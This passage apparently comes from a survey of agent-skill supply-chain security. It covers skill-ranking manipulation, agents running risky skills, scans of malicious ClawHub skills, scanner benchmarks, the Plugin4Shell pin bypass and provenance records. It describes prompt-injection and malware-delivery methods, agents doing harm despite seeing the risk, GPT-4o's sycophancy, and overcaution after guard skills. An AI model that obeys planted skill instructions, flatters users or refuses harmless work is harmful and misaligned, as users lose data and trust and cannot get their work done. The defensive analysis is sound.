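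A hostile skill does nothing until someone installs it and an agent chooses it. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested whether an attacker could make both more likely by changing only the text of SKILL.md. They used 100 popular skills from ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and ran the attacks on their own computers.

Registries often rank skills by how close their text is in meaning to the query, as scored by a search model. In one experiment, software added up to 20 tokens to a skill, about 1% of a typical file, to raise its score for a query such as "travel". The altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases with a search model from OpenAI, but in only 53% and 45% of cases with two open search models.

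The altered skills reached the top ten in 80% of OpenAI searches. Each competed with only 20 others, so a skill placed at random would have reached the top ten about half the time. The average gain of 6.7 places is still large for such a small change.

Real registries also consider popularity. Saha and colleagues therefore tried a ranking formula modelled on ClawHub's:

score = word match + similarity in meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

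Downloads count logarithmically, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds no more than going from 100 to 1,000, and popularity gives established skills limited protection. The altered skills beat the originals in 74% of cases when they had an average number of downloads. In a test with brand-new skills, the altered versions won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the originals had gained downloads.

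In the selection test, an agent had to choose between an original skill and a copy that did the same thing. The copy's description had one extra sentence, which either claimed that the skill was the best, secure or actively maintained, or told the agent to choose it. Four models, including GPT-5, each made 2,000 choices. They picked the copy 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Claims of superiority and direct commands worked best. *MCPXKIT* (2025) found a similar effect with MCP tools. The agent chose tools that were described as the best option more than 70% of the time, though in only ten runs.

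The extra sentence may not explain the whole effect. In the examples that Saha and colleagues print, the copy also has "-pro" added to its name, which might by itself make a model more likely to choose it. Agents also seldom choose between two identical skills, and a real difference in function would probably weaken the effect. Even so, the agents had no way to check any of the claims, and an attacker could write that a skill is actively maintained just as an honest author could.

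### How agents handle risky real skills

Many attack experiments use injections that researchers wrote. *Skill-Inject* (2026), for instance, planted 71 in 23 skills. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 263 risky skills from two public marketplaces. Of these, 139 are plainly malicious, and the other 124 are dangerous only in some contexts, for example if the agent does something the user never authorized.

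The researchers paired each skill with an innocent request and a sealed test environment containing fake passwords and imitation online services. The agent could always complete the request safely. Thirteen models ran in Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI, for a total of 15 combinations. These are the shares of runs that ended in each way for eight of them, leaving out technical failures:

| Harness and model | Did harm, no sign of recognizing the risk | Recognized the risk, did harm anyway | Warned and stopped | Warned and finished safely | Finished safely, no warning |
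|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 36.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 30.4% | 27.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 16.7% | 2.7% | 0% | 73.8% | 6.8% |
| Codex, GLM 5.1 | 15.2% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 63.1% | 8.0% |
| Claude Code, GLM 5.1 | 14.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 62.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 2.7% | 17.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.6% | 5.3% | 38.4% | 36.1% | 4.9% |
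| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 15.6% | 26.2% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.6% | 8.0% | 0.4% | 64.3% | 6.8% |

GPT-5.4 took the harmful action without any sign of recognizing the risk in 44 of 263 runs (16.73%). In another seven runs, it recognized the risk but did harm anyway, sometimes warning only after the damage was done. In most of the remaining runs, it warned the user and finished the task another way.

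An agent can produce a safe result without understanding the danger. Claude Haiku 4.5 did harm about as rarely as GPT-5.4, but in 28% of runs it avoided the harmful action without mentioning the danger. The user would then keep the skill, and the agent might carry out the harmful action the next time.

These rates could understate the risk for deployers who install skills without a warning, because every agent tested had a system prompt that put the user's goals above the skill's instructions and raised the possibility of hidden risks. A small model, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, judged the runs, so some labels are probably wrong, although it had the logs and a description of safe behaviour to work from.

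### What the model and the harness contribute

The share of runs that did harm in this experiment varied more with the model than with the harness. Within Codex, it ranged from 18.6% with GLM 5.1 to 39.2% with GPT-5.1 Codex Mini. Only two models ran in more than one harness. Moving from Codex to Claude Code lowered DeepSeek V3.2's rate from 33.5% to 30.0% (nine fewer harmful runs) and raised GLM 5.1's from 18.6% to 20.9% (six more).

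Liu and colleagues found that agents in Claude Code often warned and stopped when a task was risky, while those in Codex and Gemini CLI almost never did. They say the harness determines whether an agent can stop a risky task, but most of the difference could just as well come from the models. The high stopping rates come from Claude models, which ran only in Claude Code. GLM 5.1 stopped in 6.1% of runs in Claude Code and 1.5% in Codex, so the harness may have some effect.

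*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites two other studies in which the model mattered far more than the harness. In one, by Gringras, the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety. Averages like these can hide large effects in particular combinations of model and harness, such as the increase in harm that Feng and colleagues measured when GLM-5.3 ran in Codex instead of Mini-SWE-agent.

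Liu and colleagues also tested a defence, a *guard skill* containing safety instructions based on the benchmark's own list of dangers. When four agents could choose whether to load it, the share of runs that did harm fell by only 1 to 4 percentage points, probably because an agent has to suspect a problem before it looks for help. When the researchers loaded the guard skill in advance, the share fell by 11 to 21 points, reaching 7.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the agents were then overcautious with 22.5% of a separate set of harmless skills, compared with 1.9% when loading was optional.

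### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Stronger models handle risky skills better. The share of runs that did harm fell from 53% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.4's rate was half that of GPT-5.1 Codex Mini. The difference was smaller among models with the lowest rates. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest, at 17.1%, only 3.4 points below the much smaller Haiku 4.5. None of these models is a current flagship, so today's best may do better.

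The remaining failures will probably be hard to prevent. Averaged over all the combinations, agents did harm with 22.0% of the plainly malicious skills and 35.6% of those that were dangerous only in context. For the second kind, the agent has to work out what the user would have agreed to, and it can't determine that from the skill's text. When skills tried to take over the agent's controls, agents did harm in about half of the runs and warned the user in only 19%. They did harm in 19% of runs with skills that tried to send data out, perhaps because developers have trained models to look for that.

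The earlier MCPTox finding that more capable models are more vulnerable to poisoned tool descriptions doesn't necessarily contradict this. The models tested were older and were given no warning, and developers have since had time to train against such attacks. Greater capability helps the attacker unless the model treats the instructions as suspicious, in which case it helps the user.

Hostile templates are a harder case because the planted instruction arrives in the system message, where a good model is supposed to follow instructions. In the *BadTemplate* tests, models from the large providers followed it most reliably. A strong model might still refuse an instruction to mislead the user, but neither template study tested a current flagship model. If the instruction looks like a plausible deployer request, such as adding a link to every answer, even a very capable model would have little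 reason to refuse.

### From success rates to risk

A deployer's risk depends on more than the attack success rate:

risk per installation = chance that the artifact is hostile × chance that it becomes active × attack success rate

Most attack experiments measure only the last term, because the researchers supply the hostile artifact themselves and make sure it becomes active. Liu and colleagues revised their tasks until the risky step came up in trial runs, which is sensible for a benchmark but makes the tasks unlike a random sample of user requests. The work on skill wording gives evidence about how likely a hostile skill is to be found and chosen, but not about how many such skills exist.

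Suppose 20% of active hostile skills lead an agent to do harm, and every installed skill becomes active. Each installation then has a 0.2% chance of causing harm if one installed skill in 100 is hostile, and a 0.002% chance if one in 10,000 is. The experiments give no evidence for one figure over the other.

An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous, because an installed artifact is used many times. If a poisoned tool description works 4% of the time and each use is independent, the chance that it works at least once in 50 uses is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that ignores a planted rule once will often ignore it again. But an attacker with thousands of installations needs the attack to work in only a few of them.

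## Scans of public marketplaces and reports of real attacks

Researchers and security companies have scanned public marketplaces to find out how many shared skills are dangerous. Their estimates range from about 2% to 37%. The scans cover different marketplaces and dates, but much of the gap comes from what each scan counts as a problem.

### Three scans and what they counted

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from the marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced skills. They dropped duplicates, very short files, and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. Automatic filters picked out candidates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review, and it flagged 26.1% of the 31,132 skills as having at least one vulnerability. In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the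 skills the system flagged had a real vulnerability, and it flagged 82.5% of the skills that had one.

In early February 2026, the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, and found at least one critical issue in 534 of them (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*). Snyk checked some of the flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious, but didn't have time to check them all.

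VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, has published a series on skills. *From Automation to Infection* (2026) covered just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills and found malicious characteristics in "hundreds" of them. By October, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) was drawing on 35,878 skills, the largest of the three samples. However, these skills had been submitted for scanning, and people may be more likely to submit a skill they already distrust, so even a large sample can give a poor estimate of what a marketplace contains.

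| Scan | Skills | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 | 31,132 | 26.1% | Any risky pattern, including careless ones |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | 3,984 | 13.4% | At least one critical issue, by automatic scan |
| The same scan | 3,984 | 1.9% | Malicious, confirmed by hand |
| VirusTotal, February 2026 | 3,016 | "Hundreds" | Malicious characteristics, by automatic scan |

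The 37% comes from Snyk's announcement. In the headline, Snyk (2026) claimed prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. According to the text below it, 1,467 is the number of skills with any kind of security issue (36.8%). Only 2.6% of ClawHub skills showed signs of prompt injection, and 76 malicious payloads were confirmed.

The post also states that 10.9% of ClawHub skills contain passwords or keys, but the technical report and a later summary by the same researchers, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, give 0.7%. The figure for suspicious downloads is also 10.9%, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong row.

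### Careless skills and malicious ones

A skill can be dangerous because its author made a mistake. Liu and colleagues sorted their flagged skills by the most serious pattern in each. About half of them, or 12.8% of the full sample, had only low-severity patterns, such as requesting more permissions than necessary or using an outside library without pinning its version. Another 8.1% had patterns that could come from carelessness or malice, such as sending data to a fixed outside address.

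The remaining 5.2% had high-severity patterns, such as hidden instructions or deliberately unreadable code. Liu and colleagues write that these patterns strongly suggest malicious intent. However, when they manually reviewed the 87 skills that looked most dangerous, they found clear signs of malice in 23. Most of the others could have been either malicious or careless, such as a backup tool that sends files to the wrong place. The 5.2% is therefore not a malware rate. The 23 confirmed cases are less than 0.1% of the sample, but that is a minimum because nobody reviewed the rest in the same way.

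Some skills also need to do things that look dangerous. In a smaller sample, the scan flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills. When the researchers reviewed 60 of these, about two thirds behaved as a legitimate testing tool would. On the other hand, the scan may have missed malicious skills, because 17.3% of the skills originally collected disappeared before the analysis and marketplaces may have removed many of them for being malicious.

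A skill can expose agents to attack even if it contains nothing malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill from Moltbook, a social network for agents, that runs every few hours and tells the agent to download new versions of the skill's instructions. They found no attack in it, but whoever controls the website could change the behaviour of every agent that uses the skill.

Careless and malicious skills need different responses. If a skill is careless, its author can pin a library or remove an unnecessary permission. If it steals passwords, the marketplace should delete it and warn everyone who installed it. A single percentage that combines both kinds is of little use in deciding how much of each response is needed.

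A scan's results also depend on when it was run. Snyk's detector for suspicious downloads flagged about 430 skills, or 10.9% of ClawHub. Attackers had added nearly 400 skills with such downloads to the registry in the preceding week, so one campaign probably accounts for most of Snyk's critical findings. Liu and colleagues had collected their sample before that campaign began.

### The ClawHub campaign

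OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes a campaign that began on 27 January 2026, in which skills posed as tools for cryptocurrency trading, social media and other common tasks. Their long, professional-looking instructions listed an additional program as a requirement. Anyone who installed it, or let an agent install it, got malware designed to steal passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

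The attackers didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because installing a skill often involves a set-up step. In one case that VirusTotal examined, no antivirus engine flagged the skill itself, which contained little more than directions for getting the harmful program from another website.

Published counts of the malicious skills vary widely. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives one of the earliest. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites one of the later counts, by the security company Antiy, alongside its own collection.

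| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 230 | ThaiCERT | ClawHub and GitHub, 27 January to 1 February |
| 314 | VirusTotal | One account, and still growing |
| 386 | OpenSourceMalware | Seven accounts, up to early February |
| 76 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Flagged skills confirmed by hand |
| 1,184 | Antiy, cited by Guo and colleagues | A coordinated campaign on ClawHub |
| 703 | Guo and colleagues | Malicious ClawHub skills from 50 accounts, including deleted ones |

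These counts overlap, so adding them would count some skills more than once. VirusTotal's 314 skills came from an account called hightower6eu, to which OpenSourceMalware attributes 354 of its 386. Snyk's count of 76 is lower because it depends on how many flagged skills the researchers had time to inspect. Antiy's total is the hardest to reconcile with the others because the company didn't publish its samples. The total may cover a longer period or include more copies.

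OpenSourceMalware's total is also slightly unclear. Its report describes a first wave of 28 skills and a second of 386, which would make 414. But the skill counts for each account add up to 386 only if the first-wave accounts are included, so the total is probably 386. Of the first 30 skills it lists, the report marks three as not malicious.

The share of malicious skills also depends on the size of the registry. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, the security company Bitdefender reported malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. The 386 skills OpenSourceMalware counted would have been nearly 10% of the skills Snyk scanned, but ClawHub has since grown to more than 64,000 skills, of which 386 would be 0.6%. Neither the 17% nor the 10% is a good estimate of the risk on ClawHub today.

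The malware was real, and several groups examined it, but the number of victims is much less certain. The hightower6eu account had almost 7,000 downloads, but a download doesn't show that anyone ran the additional program, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts. Neither OpenSourceMalware nor VirusTotal identifies anyone who lost money or data.

Most of the skills were still available when OpenSourceMalware last updated its report on 3 February. Two days later, Snyk could still install eight of its 76 confirmed cases. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal.

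### One campaign in most of the data

In June 2026, Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench, a set of malicious skills for testing scanners. Of its 3,944 samples, 703 are skills that attackers had published. Two researchers read each of these and confirmed it was malicious. A language model made another 3,214 by inserting attacks into copies of harmless skills. A coding agent ran each of these in a sealed environment, and the sample entered the benchmark only if checks confirmed the attack. A prompt injection sample also passed if the agent recognized the attack and refused, so passing does not show that the injection worked.

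The 703 wild skills are very similar to one another. In 609 of them (86.6%), the main behaviour was delivering malware, nearly always through a fake additional program. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 (81%). Attackers can easily produce such numbers by uploading copies. OpenSourceMalware lists 28 versions of a single "auto-updater" skill, whose names differ only in a few random characters. A scan counts this one attack as 28 malicious skills.

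Guo and colleagues' collection method probably increased the share of skills that came from a few accounts. They started from public reports and then looked for other skills by the same accounts, so the most prolific attackers contributed the most samples. This method would make it much harder to find an attacker who published one subtle skill under a new name. The 81% figure is therefore good evidence that a few accounts produced most of the known malicious skills, but weaker evidence about the unknown ones.

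Only 12 skills found in the wild (1.7%) mainly attacked the agent's own instructions or goals. One rewrote the agent's prompt to make the agent serve the attacker's project and spread it to other agents. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) also describes skills that change how an agent behaves in later sessions.

Snyk's figures seem to contradict this, since 91% of its confirmed malicious skills used prompt injection, but the difference is mostly in how the term is defined. Snyk counts any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, which can include a disguised command in the set-up steps. Guo and colleagues classify most skills of that kind as malware delivery.

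### How well scanners detect malicious skills

A scanner that recognizes one large campaign can look excellent on the wild skills and miss most other attacks. Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners made for skills, some in more than one mode. They also ran them on 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they assumed to be harmless. These are the results for five:

| Scanner | All malicious skills caught | Wild malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
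|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills found in the wild that delivered malware, but only 9.1% of those that mainly stole passwords or keys. Malware delivery, the one common behaviour, accounted for about 98% of its detections among skills found in the wild. VirusTotal had also analysed hundreds of skills from the largest account months earlier, so some of these detections may have been matches to files it had already analysed.

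Guo and colleagues write that VirusTotal came second on the wild skills, but their breakdown by behaviour implies that Sentry's scanner caught at least 648 of the 703, which would put Sentry ahead of VirusTotal. The choice of test set strongly affects the ranking but doesn't reverse it.

The abstract of *MalSkillBench* also misstates the main result. It reports that the best scanner caught 98.4% of code injections (attacks in a skill's scripts or code blocks) and "collapses" on prompt injection. In the results, 98.4% is the Sentry scanner's rate on the whole benchmark. Sentry caught 99.8% of code injections and 97.6% of prompt injections. The other scanners fell further on prompt injection: AI-Infra-Guard from 99.2% to 74.8%, and Cisco's scanner from 96.5% to 83.1% with a language model and from 46.9% to 18.7% without one.

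Prompt injections are harder to detect because harmless skills also contain instructions, so a scanner has to determine whether each instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. AI-Infra-Guard caught only 35.8% of attacks that planted biased or false content in an agent's answers, and Cisco's scanner caught 32.1% when using a language model.

Sentry's scanner has a different weakness in that it flags many harmless skills. If 100 of a marketplace's 10,000 skills were malicious, then at the rates in the table the scanner would catch 98 of them but also flag about 2,300 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 25 would be correct. That may be acceptable if people review every warning, but a marketplace that blocked all flagged skills would lose almost a quarter of its harmless ones. One general prompt-injection detector in the study flagged every malicious skill, but also all 4,000 harmless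 ones.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain. The skills counted as harmless had already passed ClawHub's screening. If VirusTotal took part in that screening, it would rarely flag them in the test, making its false-alarm rate look better than it is. Some of the 4,000 may also be undetected malicious skills, in which case a few of Sentry's "false alarms" were correct.

Tests by a scanner's own developers can make it look even better. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. But they had found the malicious skills by checking what their detectors flagged, so the detectors were bound to do well on them. Zero false alarms in 100 skills is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Guo and colleagues' much lower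 figure for Snyk's scanner may underestimate it, because they list the scanner as using only fixed rules, while Snyk says it also uses language models.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company AIR got a harmless test skill past several skill scanners and, by its own count, onto 26,000 agents.

Attackers have had similar success. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that since July 2026 someone has been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular skills that contain malware. One was still on skills.sh in late November, after passing three separate security audits. AIR counted 487 public repositories with the malicious files on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks, so the number of infected repositories is again a poor guide to the number of attackers. Another 20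 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had added the files with a stolen access token. This confirms that at least one developer was harmed, though the token may not have been stolen through a skill.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious later

A scan at publication can't detect what an author adds later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes one such case from July 2026. On 2 July, an attacker copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name. By 5 July, the copy's skills were listed on skills.sh. They were still identical to the real ones, so a scan would have correctly passed them.

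On 11 July, the attacker added a set-up guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. Most of the text that an agent or reviewer would read first remained harmless. The main skill file included an instruction to open the guide only when Paperclip needed to be installed. Anyone who had vetted the skills on 5 July would have had to check them again on or after 11 July, and read every file, to find the change.

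The skills appeared among the most popular on skills.sh that day and again later in July. Zenity Labs reported them at the start of August, and the companies behind skills.sh and GitHub removed them within 12 hours. Copies may remain in other repositories and on users' computers.

The same attacker also published two ordinary software packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Other researchers identified one within two hours and the other within one hour, whereas the malicious skills lasted about three weeks. This is only one attacker, but the difference suggests that the established package registry had much faster monitoring than the skill marketplace.

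TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put the campaign's "1.7 million downloads" in its headline. That figure is the sum of the install counters of every skill in the family, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, so a person who installed the family was probably counted once for each skill. By August, individual counters were near 300,000, which is a better upper estimate of the number of installations than 1.7 million.

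Even 300,000 may be far too high, because one person or automated system can install a skill many times. One of the skills already had 2,264 installs three days after the attacker created the repository, so the attacker may have inflated the counters. Zenity Labs ran the skills in a test environment, where they collected credentials and sent them out. The test confirmed that the attack worked but did not measure how often it succeeded on real users' machines.

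Checking the publisher's name carefully would have exposed these clones. That check would not have protected users in September 2026, when attackers added password-stealing malware to genuine MemTensor packages, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026).

### Instructions and settings already in a folder

Some configurations take effect without anyone choosing to install them. In October 2026, a planted AGENTS.md turned up in a Downloads folder. Browsers save files from many sources to that folder, so someone who starts a coding agent there to sort documents could give it a stranger's instructions. Such a file is evidence of an attempted attack, but only a record of the agent's actions could show whether it followed the instructions.

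A settings file can do more than an instruction file because the harness or editor carries out its contents without going through a model. In June 2026, a worm (a program that copies itself) wrote itself into the settings files of coding agents and editors. These files help a worm spread because developers often store them with a project, so anyone who copies the project gets them too.

Guo and colleagues describe a skill that used the same route, adding a command to Claude Code's settings that downloaded and ran the attacker's code at the start of every session. Deleting the skill wouldn't have removed the command. Google Cloud describes a settings file that could download and run code when a user opened the project folder in an editor such as Visual Studio Code. An analyst at Google's security company Mandiant confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it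 was already tracking. This is stronger evidence than a scanner's warning, but it doesn't show how many people opened the folder.

A marketplace can scan the skills it lists, but it has no control over files that arrive with a project or a download, as in these cases. Deployers have to find out which files their harness loads automatically and check them for changes.

### Harm without a hostile author

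A skill can also become harmful without any change to its text, even if its author is honest, because a web address in it becomes dangerous. Authors often put a made-up address in an example, assuming that nobody uses it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the security company Manifold found some of these addresses sending visitors to scam sites. They appeared in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. These figures measure how widely people had copied or reused the addresses, not how many agents or users visited them.

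The best-known non-malicious failure affected ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The update reached a very large number of people, but OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of how many it harmed.

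OpenAI attributed the problem mainly to training. On 2 May, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. It also said ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make the effect worse in some cases. It gave no percentages and didn't name the system prompt as a cause.

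Late on 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly. The next day it started to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Willison compared the prompts from before and after the edit. The older one asked the model to match the user's tone, and the newer one told it to avoid flattery. The older wording may have contributed to the problem, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much, because the company published no test of both prompts on the same model.

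Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. A developer who copied ChatGPT's system prompt on 28 April would have got an emergency correction for a model that OpenAI was already withdrawing.

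## Provenance records borrowed from software supply chains

A note with the date, the model and the reason for the edit would have warned that developer. Software engineers keep notes like this about code they reuse. An artifact's *provenance* is a record of where it came from, who made it and how they changed it. Methods for keeping these records are well developed, and during 2026 several groups adapted them to skills, prompts and agents. They are good at detecting that a file has changed, but the original methods weren't designed to show whether a model will still respond to the file as it did for the author.

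### One skill, four kinds of record

Suppose a developer called Mara publishes a skill for filling in PDF forms, and a company wants to install it. The skill's folder contains SKILL.md, forms.md and a Python script.

The company first needs to know whether it has the same files that Mara published. A *hash*, or digest, is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file's contents. With the common formula SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so a single changed letter is obvious. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) proposes combining the hashes of all the files in a skill's folder, in a fixed order, into one hash. The company has to get the correct hash from a source it trusts, because an attacker who replaces the folder can also replace a hash printed next to it.

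Mara can add a digital signature to show that the files come from her. Older systems require her to keep a secret key safe for years, but Sigstore, a free signing service, doesn't. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as a GitHub workflow's, and receives a certificate that soon expires. Mara then signs the skill, and Sigstore adds the signature to a public log. Anyone can search the log, so she could notice a signature in her name that she didn't make. The log doesn't show which marketplace delivered the skill, and the signature is identical if somebody uploads the same folder to a second marketplace.

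The company may also want to know how Mara's package was made. An *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact that others can check, and in-toto is a common format for them. Each attestation identifies the artifact by hash and gives a type of claim and the claim itself. SLSA, a set of rules for secure builds, uses this format to record which service built a package, from which source and with which instructions. This record is valuable for a compiled program because a reader can't easily tell whether the program matches its source code. A skill, however, is mostly readable text, and its attestation might show only that a GitHub workflow packed the folder from a particular commit (a saved state of the repository). That is evidence against tampering during packaging, but it doesn't explain why Mara wrote a particular sentence in forms.md.

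A *bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the parts a system contains, usually in SPDX or CycloneDX format. For Mara's skill, it would include the Python library that reads PDFs and the library's version. If someone later discovers a flaw in that library, the company can search its bills of materials to find the skill. The list probably wouldn't include a language model, because the skill doesn't contain one.

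All of these records depend on whoever makes them. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows that a known signer produced a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement may still be false or leave out something important.

### Plugin4Shell

An accurate record protects users only if software acts on it. Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces. A plugin is a package that can contain skills and tool servers, and a marketplace lists where to download each one. The marketplace can pin a plugin to one commit, which the version-control program Git identifies by a 40-character hash. A reviewer checks the code at that commit, and the agent should install exactly that code from then on.

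In September 2026, the security company AIR reported that four agents didn't reliably do this. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes an attack by someone who controls a plugin's repository, for example because they stole the maintainer's account. It works as follows:

1. The attacker creates a new branch (a separate line of versions) in the repository and uses the pinned hash as its name.
2. They put malicious code on this branch and make it the default.
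3. The agent asks Git for the pinned hash. Git finds both a commit and a branch that match, and picks the branch.
4. The agent installs the malicious code and reports that it has installed the pinned commit.

Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot all had this flaw. Gemini CLI had a variant in which it downloaded the right commit but then opened a branch the attacker had named FETCH_HEAD. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) describes a one-line fix. After the download, the agent checks which commit is actually in the folder and stops if it isn't the pinned one.

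AIR told the companies about the flaw in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no fix for Copilot as of 27 September, and Google decided not to patch Gemini CLI because it is retiring the program. Claude Code's release notes don't mention the fix, so a user who relied on them would have seen no reason to update quickly.

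AIR's headline refers to "millions of agents affected", which means that they had the flaw, not that anyone attacked them. The version of the attack that uses a hash as a branch name requires a plugin hosted outside GitHub, because GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes. AIR sells a competing marketplace, which it says was not vulnerable. But the flaw is real, since OpenAI's public list of changes includes a check on plugin hashes. An attacker could also plausibly control a repository, as AIR had earlier reported the hijacking of 925 skills through the repositories behind them.

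The catalogue contained the correct hash throughout, so an audit of it would have found nothing wrong. The missing check should have run on the user's computer after the download.

Tool permissions have a similar gap between what a file declares and what the harness enforces. A skill can list tools in its `allowed-tools` field, and *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how different harnesses treat that list. Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent let the skill use the listed tools without asking the user, but the list didn't stop it from using others. LangChain's Deep Agents harness showed the list to the model but didn't enforce it.

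The researchers also gave Deep Agents a rule against changing a protected file. The rule stopped the agent's file-editing tool, but a script in the skill could still change the file through a shell command. When the researchers required approval for every shell command and rejected the one that ran the script, the file stayed unchanged. Someone who copies a skill to another harness therefore needs to test the controls there, even if the skill's declarations are identical.

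Some designs do connect the record to a control. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a skill's file includes a verification level. If nobody has verified the skill, the harness prompts a person for approval before every irreversible action. For a verified skill, it does so only for actions that the verified file doesn't cover. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) sketches a bundle of evidence that comes with a skill. The harness would recheck this evidence at start-up instead of relying on the author's word.

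### Pinned skills that fetch their instructions

A correctly enforced pin covers only the files in the package. Suppose Mara's SKILL.md tells the agent to read the latest instructions on her website before it starts. The hash covers the web address but not the page. Mara, or anyone who takes over her website, can change what the agent does without changing the skill's hash. The Moltbook skill, which tells agents to download new instructions every few hours, works this way.

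Scanners can flag such skills. In March 2026, an automated Snyk audit gave one skill a medium-risk warning about a "runtime URL that controls agent", according to the skill's marketplace page, skills.sh's *claude-plugins-reference-2026* (2026).

The simplest remedy is to copy the web page into the package so that the hash covers it. The company then has to approve each update, which is more work but is the purpose of pinning. Alternatively, the harness could hash whatever it downloads and reject anything nobody has approved. If neither is practical, the harness should at least save the downloaded text so that investigators can see what the agent read.

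Tools that run on a supplier's servers are harder to pin. A deployer can hash a tool's description to detect changes in its wording, but the supplier can change the program behind it without the deployer noticing.

### Records designed for agents

Chu proposes an *agent bill of materials*, which adds the prompts, tool servers and fine-tuning data that an ordinary software bill of materials leaves out. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents SkillFortify, a tool that lists installed skills in the CycloneDX format, which many companies already use for software. The tool also writes a *lockfile*, which fixes the versions of the skills and of everything they depend on. Such lists can't be equally exact for every part, because a deployer can hash a prompt, but for a model on a provider's servers it can record only the name and version that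 the provider gives.

In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) use rule-based agents to compile a bill of materials. The bill records which software packages a program actually loads and how they change over time, so it is more useful for a skill's scripts than for its instructions.

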